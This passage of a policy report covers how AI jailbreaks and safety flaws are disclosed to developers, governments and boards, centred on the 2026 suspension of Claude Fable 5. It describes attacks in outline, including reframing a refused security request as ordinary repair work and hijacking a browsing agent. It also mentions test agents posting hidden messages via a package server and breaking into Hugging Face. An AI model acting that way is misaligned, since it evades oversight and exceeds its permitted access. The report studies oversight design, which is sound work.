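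Some evidence should not be shared even under an embargo. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 systems has instructions for finders on handling child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess for any reason. FLARE-AI includes guidance on such material. A jailbreak report that contains a model's complete answer to a question about pathogens raises a related concern, even where it's legal to possess. For dangerous instructions, a sensible rule would be to send the prompt and the answer to different people, so that a competitor can test its own model without receiving usable instructions.

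Developers can also share warnings privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A warning can therefore reach a competitor under terms the companies have already agreed, without the finder having to know whom to contact.

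The agreement didn't include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's tests sixteen months later. Anthropic reports that in 2026 the Forum announced plans to share with a broader range of organisations outside its membership. That would help only if the companies with the weakest safeguards joined and acted on what they received. Google was a member from the start, yet its Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed against techniques that were already public. Because members share in confidence, outsiders can't tell how often one company's warning has led another to fix a flaw.

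### What government testers saw in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that outsiders can work on unfixed weaknesses before publication. In September 2025, both companies described a summer of testing with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*; Anthropic, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*).

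CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which uses a web browser and other software on a person's behalf, and kept testing it after its release in July. It found two new security flaws. By combining them with a way of hijacking the agent, CAISI staff could take control of the computer the agent was using and act as the user on websites where that person had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Its engineers could fix them like any other server weakness because the flaws were in software that OpenAI runs itself.

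The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which are harder to repair, starting in May with ChatGPT Agent and moving on to GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute's staff prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some protections, and access to the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to stricter enforcement of OpenAI's policies or further training of its filters. The one-day repair therefore doesn't show how long jailbreaks take to fix. More training usually improves a filter, but measuring the improvement requires another round of testing.

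Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic let the institutes test early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen both requests and answers. It gave them internal documentation, versions with different levels of protection, and the scores the filters gave to each attack. One universal jailbreak they found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking that single technique. That was probably the better repair, but it would have been hard to fit within any fixed embargo, because redesigning a system takes longer than adding a filter.

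Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include, and both describe findings that led to improvements, so they are weak evidence about reports that a company disputed or set aside. They do weaken the claim that technical detail must stay with employees until a repair is complete, since two governments' testers held such detail for months without any known leak. Those testers were unusually well suited to the role, though. They had found the flaws themselves, so sharing details with them didn't increase the number of people who knew, and they had the skill to check whether a repair worked.

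Neither institute could make a company delay a release, but a board safety committee like OpenAI's can. If outside testers have broken the biological safeguards of a model due for release in three weeks, the committee's members need to know that, and whether the same testers have tried again since the company fixed them. They don't need to read a dozen technical reports, which they could not judge.

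## The Fable 5 suspension: a jailbreak reported to the government

In June 2026 US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw a released model because of a jailbreak, which neither testing institute could have done. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, for finding flaws in software. Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters meant to block its strongest hacking abilities.

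On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after about 18 days.

### Who found the jailbreak and who heard first

Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that he worried about every company's most capable models.

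Amazon gave officials its report that night, and at least five other companies contacted the administration by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Anthropic probably had the finding before the government did, but not long before, since Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to officials. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Amazon was acting on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) relayed a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If that is right, Jassy was responding to a request rather than bypassing Anthropic.

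Anthropic seems to have been unsure which document the government had. The company first wrote that it had reviewed "the report", according to the copy of its 12 June statement in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It later changed this to a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

### The order and the settlement

Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) links the 90-minute deadline to the formal order instead.

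Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order arrived at 5:21 pm. A script Willison was running lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 pm.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not describe the jailbreak. Anthropic said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of it.

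Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, DW reported.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

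### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's best argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company gave weaker models the tasks in Amazon's report, and several could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified a recall, companies would have to stop releasing new models.

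Anthropic also objected to the process. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had told the government about the release beforehand. A source close to Anthropic first told Axios that officials had not objected. Anthropic later claimed in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that officials had explicitly approved the release.

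Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read the paper at Anthropic's request. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to search it for security problems but complied when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned its answers into test scripts, partly by hand. Moussouris concluded that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse for defenders. The new filter blocks the technique, but it seems to have made the model worse for defenders, as she predicted.

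She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she appears to have been the only outside expert to read the paper. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but she acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the paper. Their signatures show how much defenders valued the models but are weak evidence about this jailbreak.

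### The officials' case

Anthropic had warned that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so its justification for selling Fable 5 to the public depended entirely on the safeguards. When a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government showed a way past them, officials asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and that the company prioritized keeping its consumer product online over safety (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

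Officials also had reason to discount the company's reassurance. Anthropic's 12 June statement mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws. The company acknowledged the exploit code on 30 June. The rules it later published for Fable 5's filters listed exploit development among the things to block. The code may have been one of the test scripts that Moussouris described, since a script that checks a patch often has to attempt the attack. Even so, calling the flaws minor left out that the filters had missed something they were meant to catch.

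The officials' strongest point is that a pause, unlike a successful attack, can be reversed. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi argued that there had been no real jailbreak but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when asked. That seems right for a pause of a day or two to check the report, but much less clear for one with no stated end. If Anthropic's account of the 1 pm call is accurate, officials also had not told the company what to fix.

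The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic already supplied to vetted partners with fewer safeguards. An older dispute over access to Mythos may explain it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

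Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked, and that the White House did not raise Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak. If officials were acting partly out of concern about Chinese access, a better filter could not have resolved that concern.

### What evidence became public

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Anthropic's comparison tests and Moussouris's review are also public, but Amazon's paper is not. Amazon said it does not disclose the details of such discussions with governments.

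The government's assessment is just as hard to examine. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such analysis was CAISI's responsibility. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

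Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public knows CAISI's view only through this statement, which Anthropic worded. If it is accurate, it weakens the case that the order was urgent, since the old safeguards were the ones Amazon had got past.

### Which disclosure steps the parties followed

| Usual step | What happened with Fable 5 |
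|---|---|
| Report the flaw to the maker | Amazon told Anthropic, probably before it told the government |
| Allow time to respond | Anthropic had two days at most before officials knew, then somewhere between 90 minutes and most of a day before the order |
| Share a reproduction | Anthropic had a report but could not be sure it matched the government's; officials described theirs orally |
| Agree on severity | Anthropic called the finding narrow, and Sacks compared the model to a cyberweapon |
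| Test the fix | CAISI tested the new safeguards by 30 June |
| Publish an account | Anthropic did so on 30 June |

Google's software policy and Anthropic's own policy allow seven days even for a flaw that attackers are already using, and no public account describes an attack that used this jailbreak. Amazon did not expose users by telling the government, because it did so in confidence rather than publishing the jailbreak. The report took a poor route, though, going from a chief executive to the Treasury secretary when CAISI had the skill to test it and had worked with Anthropic on jailbreaks the year before. Everyone who needed to know about the flaw heard within days, but the disclosure failed in that nobody had agreed who would check it.

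Officials then used export law, which did not fit the problem. It let them demand a licence, but they wanted Anthropic to repair a filter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had consistently treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries to restrict foreign nationals everywhere. One of Anthropic's customers sued. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for people who run disclosure programmes, objected that there was no published technical threshold and no visible way to appeal.

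A board can respond more precisely by ordering a stricter filter, limiting a feature to vetted customers, or stopping new sign-ups while engineers work on the flaw. But directors cannot meet, read a report and choose among these options in 90 minutes. They would need to be told when the finder's report arrives, and to have decided beforehand who may pause a model in their absence.

### Acting on a summary

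An overseer who hears only that "researchers bypassed the safeguards" has to guess whether the jailbreak is serious, and the case for suspending the model depends on that guess. In a simplified example, leaving a serious jailbreak open for two weeks does 100 units of harm, leaving a minor one open does none, and suspending the model for two weeks does its users 10 units of harm. If *p* is the chance that the jailbreak is serious, the expected harm from leaving the model up is 100*p*, so suspension is better whenever *p* is above 10%.

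The overseer could also spend a day testing whether the jailbreak is serious. The table assumes that the test is accurate, that harm and costs build up at a steady rate, and that a suspension follows only if the jailbreak proves serious.

| Chance that the jailbreak is serious | Leave the model up | Suspend for two weeks | Test for a day, model up | Test for a day, model down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
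| 5% | 5 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

An overseer who starts with a 5% estimate that such a report is serious ignores every one, including the one in twenty that is. If the estimate starts at 20%, perhaps because the developer has called the underlying model dangerous, the overseer suspends the model every time and is wrong in four cases out of five. Both responses are sensible given what the overseer knows. Testing for a day is better than either policy, and the initial estimate then determines only whether the model stays available during the test.

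Real tests are less reliable than this, and restoring the model quickly won't undo the damage from an abrupt shutdown. Most of the harm might also come in the first hours, which would favour switching the model off during the test.

Still, a quick check was probably possible in June. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic was claiming that other public models could find the same flaws, and CAISI could have tested that claim itself if it had the report. Learning whether the technique also worked on harder targets would have taken longer.

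### Why a developer might stay quiet

After June, a developer that tells officials about a jailbreak has to consider that they may suspend its model. One person told Axios that the lasting effect would be that "Companies will not screw with the White House." Kessler told Congress that his bureau had tools to use against companies that bypassed the voluntary process for sharing models before release. That pressure may lead companies to submit more models for early testing, but it gives them less reason to report problems voluntarily once a model is on sale.

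No public evidence shows that a developer has withheld a jailbreak for this reason, and Anthropic has promised to report more than it did before. But the promise covers "significant" jailbreaks, and Anthropic decides which ones qualify.

Managers who expect the board to pull a product as soon as it hears of a jailbreak will similarly be tempted to wait to tell directors until engineers have a fix. Directors can reduce that temptation by stating in advance what they would do at each level of severity, which requires a scale that both sides accept.

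### What a shared severity scale needs

Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale after the controls ended. It has five levels, from informational to critical, and scores the same four things as the Frontier Model Forum's later framework. Assessors may raise the total score, for example when no quick mitigation exists, but may not lower it.

Under Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to what an attacker could already do is rated informational and scored no further. Amazon's jailbreak would probably get that rating based on Anthropic's own tests, in which other models did the same work. Officials could fairly object that the rating would reflect only what Amazon's researchers happened to obtain, and that Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it had argued for a low rating.

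The draft also gives a technique the lowest score for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. The rating therefore depends partly on the embargo, and someone has to revise it when the technique becomes known.

To have helped in June, a shared scale would have needed to specify:

- Which other models assessors must compare, on which tasks, with someone other than the developer running the comparison.
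- How hard assessors must try to extend the technique beyond the examples in the report.
- How often the attack works, over how many attempts and with how much skill.
- Who already knows the technique, and whether anyone is using it.
- What each level requires: whom the developer must tell, how long it has to respond, and what would justify starting or ending a suspension.

Anthropic's draft covers much of this, but not the last item. In its June post, the company promised a specific response only for the most severe jailbreaks, saying it would begin deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

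Nobody had formally adopted a common scale by late November 2026. Anthropic still labelled its version an early draft, and the Forum was still consulting on a separate one. Neither scale would bind the Commerce Department, which could suspend another model under the same power without using any scale.

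## What company rules let boards, trustees and outside reviewers know

A severity scale helps directors only if they hear about the jailbreak. The reporting laws barely mention boards, so whether directors hear depends mostly on each company's own rules. OpenAI's rules are in two safety frameworks and its agreements with two state attorneys general, and Anthropic's are in its scaling policy and related documents. Most of these rules cover launches, regular reports and changes to the company's structure, and few cover newly discovered flaws.

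### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the for-profit public benefit corporation that builds and sells OpenAI's models. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, agreed not to object in exchange for commitments from OpenAI. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Delaware obtained, and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI on similar terms.

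Under both agreements, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require mitigations, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. California's memorandum also calls for a contract that lets the committee approve or block the corporation's actions on safety and security, but the committee's rights to information are weaker than these powers.

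The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. He can attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees. He also receives the information that its directors regularly get, plus anything extra they get about safety and security. But the directors may know much less than management, and if managers tell no director about a flaw, the agreements don't entitle Kolter to be told either.

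OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, lets the committee require reports and information from OpenAI's leadership and lets the board reverse leadership's decisions. But directors can only ask about something they have reason to suspect. In June 2026, for example, a director would have had to guess that agents under test were using a package server to post messages to each other.

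The framework covers safeguard failures, and a universal jailbreak is one. OpenAI promises to check any reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working and to review whether its safeguards are still sufficient, but that promise has no deadline and doesn't mention the committee. If a severe risk develops quickly, an internal Safety Advisory Group can fast-track the report, and its chair coordinates with leadership. Leadership appoints the group's members, can decide without them and has the final say on which risks to accept. A few executives can therefore judge how serious a jailbreak is, accept the risk of leaving it open, and decide whether to tell the committee.

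OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California and EU rules, summarises the company's incident response plan. Staff assess a possible incident, rate its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams", then work out whether any law requires an outside report. The summary doesn't name the committee as a recipient, although the full plan might. OpenAI does promise to show the committee any material change to the framework. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee serious risks for EU purposes, but the framework sets no deadline for telling them about an incident.

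In practice the committee's work has centred on launches. When OpenAI made it independent in 2024, Peters reported in The Verge that leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, when there may have been no launch decision to prompt a briefing.

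The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". The groups want OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to explain how it informed the committee of each incident.

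The attorneys general have no right to prompt notice of a flaw either. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. California gets 21 days' notice of certain changes, including a change of control or an agreement to move OpenAI's headquarters out of the state. California can also meet senior people from the corporation every quarter. OpenAI must give the state "timely information about its operations" for these meetings, so an official could ask about security, but the memorandum sets no deadline for reporting the theft of a model.

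The existing version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it doesn't reflect that the committee now sits in the nonprofit. OpenAI has an opportunity to fix this, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

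Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in February 2026. In a summary of its commitments updated that July, Anthropic says it publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and shares them with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Each report covers the threats the company has considered, its mitigations, and its decisions about whether to continue developing and deploying its models. Outside parties can review the reports.

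A director who relied on these reports would hear about most flaws late. If a flaw turns up at a random point between two reports, the average wait for the next report is six weeks to three months, and it could be nearly six months. A jailbreak that engineers find and block between reports might get one line in the next report or none. The summary mentions no separate duty to tell the board or the Trust about a particular flaw or incident. Anthropic's procedures for responding to safety incidents are in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and other rules.

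The reports suit the Trust better than the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their main power is to elect directors, eventually a majority of them. They need to know whether the directors they chose handled the year's flaws well, and they can learn that from a report a few months later. But directors may have to decide within days whether to restrict a model. It would be odd if they had to wait longer to hear about a flaw than the government officials whom Anthropic has promised to notify of significant jailbreaks.

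### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators instead see the information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

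Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic keeps model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

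Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and sees much more. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. An evaluator at that level who discovered that a universal jailbreak had gone unfixed for months would need Anthropic's permission to publish the finding.

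On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), known as thezvi, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He wrote that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

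An agreement should let evaluators brief the board, or one named director, without management present. Publication is the wrong outlet for an unfixed jailbreak, because a careful evaluator would withhold the details and perhaps the finding itself. Without the right to brief a director, an evaluator who knew that a repair was two months late could have nobody outside management to tell.

Evaluators also depend on what staff feel free to say. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports an allegation that the three had shared confidential information with an AI safety organisation. They wrote to the Safety and Security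 Committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintain that they acted within the working norms of the time and ask for clear procedures for working with outside organisations.

Outsiders can't judge the dismissals from one side's letter and a second-hand allegation. But the researchers' request is reasonable whoever is right, because without a written rule on what employees may tell an evaluator, those who know most about a flaw have the most reason to keep quiet.

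### Committees and advisors without a right to be told

On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still largely control what outsiders see and publish. Creating a committee doesn't settle what managers must tell it. OpenAI had such a committee throughout the summer of 2026, with the power to delay releases.

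Advisors are in a weaker position than directors because they hear only what the company chooses to share. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders who would work closely with its teams. Its members could judge a security flaw better than most directors.

The table brings these arrangements together.

| Who | What the published terms provide | When | Deadline for reporting a new flaw or incident |
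|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings on major releases, reports it asks for, and material changes to the governance framework | Mostly around launches, or on request | None in the two frameworks' provisions on governance and incidents |
| The committee's chair | What the corporation's directors receive | When they receive it | None of his own |
| California's attorney general | Meetings, and notice of certain corporate changes | Quarterly or more often; 21 days ahead for the changes | None |
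| Delaware's attorney general | Notice of significant governance changes | In advance | None |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Risk Reports | Every three to six months | None in its summary of commitments |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access, with three exclusions | Continuous | None in Reuters' account; METR has to find the flaw itself |

### What boards should already expect

Cyber-risk guidance recommends that boards have some way to learn about these risks but is vague about individual flaws. Neither CISA's guidance nor the SEC's annual-report rule would require a company to tell its directors about a particular jailbreak by a particular date.

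Delaware law, which governs the duties of OpenAI's directors, is similar. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety, although managers had received warnings. In 2022 a lower Delaware court dismissed a comparable suit against directors of SolarWinds, brought after hackers used the company's software to reach its customers. Directors who neglect cyber risk may therefore face little legal danger unless they act in bad faith. The cases are a reason to set up a reporting system, but the courts didn't specify what should be reported.

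### Keeping overseers off the list until the fix

Under this position, overseers learn about a flaw once engineers have fixed it. This follows from CERT/CC's advice to share information about a flaw with the fewest people who can coordinate and repair it. But none of the sources discussed here defends applying that advice to an AI developer's own directors, so this report constructed the position. The three main arguments for it concern leaks, litigation and expertise.

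The fear of leaks is legitimate, but how much weight it deserves depends on how many people are told, which the worked example below tests, and on who they are. OpenAI's committee in 2024 included Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, who presumably has experience protecting secrets.

Companies worry that a written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit. A plaintiff can demand minutes and emails that show when directors learned of a flaw and how long they waited. The worry is realistic, since the public knows about the committee's two formal delays only because Kolter had to testify. But a trial usually comes long after the flaw, and a notice without technical detail that surfaces in 2028 would not help anyone attack a 2026 model. It would reveal who knew and what they did, which a court should be able to find out.

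Managers who expect to see their words in court may write evasively, and a short form with dates and numbers would leave them less room to do so. Privilege, the rule that protects communications with lawyers, is another concern, because evaluators could be unable to see most of an investigation that lawyers run. METR can't see privileged material at Anthropic, and at OpenAI the company's lawyers engaged CrowdStrike to help check the Hugging Face findings. Legal advice deserves protection, but a company can record facts, such as the date an engineer raised an alarm, outside the lawyers' files.

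A company can find directors and staff who can tell a good repair of a jailbreak from a bad one, which most directors couldn't do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 to serve on the committee, and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he hoped to provide expertise. California's memorandum obliges the corporation to supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if they disagree. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to oversight. The committee's members are part-time, so lack of time may be a bigger problem than lack of knowledge.

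The strongest argument against withholding news of a flaw is that managers would be judging their own work. They would rate the flaw, schedule the repair and declare it finished before anyone else knew the flaw existed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group doesn't remove this problem, because leadership appoints its members.

Engineers may never fully fix a jailbreak, so secrecy "until the fix" may have no end date. Directors would hear about the jailbreak when management decided that the attack's success rate was low enough, if they heard at all, and no one outside management could enforce a deadline.

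### Telling overseers everything at once

The nearest published defence of this position concerns outside reviewers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Because many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it is becoming an embedded evaluator. Its argument doesn't extend to directors, and the version of the position that sends them every technical report was constructed for this report.

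Apollo's argument is convincing as it applies to evaluators. Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI to fill the gaps in the transcripts it had given them, whereas a team that can search the company's systems can look for the missing material itself.

The difficulty is the volume of information. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs warned that "Employee-level access means employee-level volume" and that six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up. Krell's company sells security services, but his concern is sensible. If six full-time specialists would struggle, a part-time director with the same access would miss nearly everything.

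An evaluator may also have permission to open an incident file without knowing that it exists. OpenAI's leaders presumably could have read what their responders found in June 2026, but they still missed it. Sending everything to everyone would increase the risk of leaks without ensuring that anyone reads the relevant parts.

### Limited notice, with detail for a cleared few

Under the remaining position, every overseer gets limited notice immediately, and a few cleared people can see the technical detail if they ask. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is similar in that a small group sees the detail and a larger one gets the conclusions, but there the larger group is the public, which gets them later. Applying the idea to directors is also an extrapolation.

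This approach handles the objections to withholding fairly well. A limited notice is of little use to an attacker, and an embedded evaluator or a technically trained director can check management's severity rating. The notice also helps the committee use its existing right to demand reports, since directors would know what to ask about.

Managers can keep a board uninformed by writing a bland notice, such as "safeguard issue, medium, in progress", by refusing or delaying requests for detail, or by choosing who gets clearance. The last is a concern because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators, according to Reuters. The notice therefore needs required fields, managers must be unable to refuse detail to cleared people, and the board has to choose who is cleared.

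### Twelve overseers and one unfixed jailbreak

Suppose that a developer's staff confirm a universal jailbreak and expect to need six weeks to mitigate it. The company considers giving the technical detail to eight directors, two trustees and two evaluators. If each of the twelve has a 0.1% chance of leaking it during those weeks, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^12, or about 1.2%, by CERT/CC's formula.

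The chance that an outsider finds the same jailbreak in those six weeks is about 0.7% at RAND's rediscovery rate, 53% if someone finds it after 55 days on average, and almost 100% at the rate for the flaw that eleven people reported. At RAND's rate, the twelve overseers are a larger risk than rediscovery, but at the other two rates they add little to the risk.

That comparison leaves out the reason for briefing them, which is that pressure from overseers may speed up the repair. Let λ be the daily rate of rediscovery and *T* the number of days until the repair. The chance that the secret lasts until the repair is e^(−λ*T*). Briefing *n* people, each with a chance *p* of leaking, multiplies this by (1 − *p*)^*n*, but may bring the repair forward to day *T′*. The two effects cancel when

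*T* − *T′* = −*n* ln(1 − *p*) / λ, which is roughly *np*/λ when *p* is small.

The embargo's original length cancels out, so the result is the number of days that briefing must save. The table applies it to twelve overseers.

| Each overseer's chance of leaking | Chance that at least one leaks | Time saved to break even, RAND's rate | Rediscovery after 55 days on average | Rate with eleven reporters |
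|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 75 days | 16 hours | About an hour |
| 1% | 11.4% | 2 years | 7 days | 12 hours |
| 2% | 21.5% | 4 years | 13 days | 1 day |

If the flaw is a jailbreak that anyone with an account might find, and the overseers are careful, the briefing needs to speed up the repair by less than a day to be worthwhile. An awkward question from a director could do that. For an obscure weakness in the company's own network, the briefing would have to save 75 days, which is impossible when the repair takes six weeks, so giving all twelve the technical detail would be a mistake.

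If three cleared people get the detail and the other nine get limited notice, the chance of a leak falls from 1.2% to 0.3%. The break-even falls from 16 hours to four at the middle rate, and from 75 days to about 19 at RAND's rate. A board could achieve the 19 days if it found that the repair was short of engineers. If the three overseers are careless and each has a 2% chance of leaking, the combined chance is still 5.9%, which is a reason to choose them carefully.

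These results depend on several assumptions. The formula treats a rediscovery and a leak as equally harmful, but many people who find a jailbreak would report it. If only one finder in ten would misuse it, the break-even for careful overseers at the middle rate rises from 16 hours to about a week. A leak might also be less harmful than the model assumes, because a director is more likely to reveal that a problem exists than to repeat a working prompt. A company may also send all twelve briefings through one document system. If that system has a 1% chance of being broken into during the six weeks, the total leak risk rises from 1.2% to 2.2%. Briefing people in person or on paper would avoid this added risk.

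Nobody has measured how often directors leak such information or how much their questions speed up repairs. The calculation can't confirm the 0.1% figure, but it shows that the answer depends most on how easily outsiders could find the flaw.

### What a notification rule must specify

A company could comply with most of the documents above without its directors learning about a particular flaw for months. A rule to prevent this would have to settle six points.

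- **Trigger.** Plain facts should start the process, whatever staff think of the severity. Examples are a confirmed universal jailbreak, a model under test reaching the internet without permission, an intruder on the company's systems, or any report that the company files with an authority.
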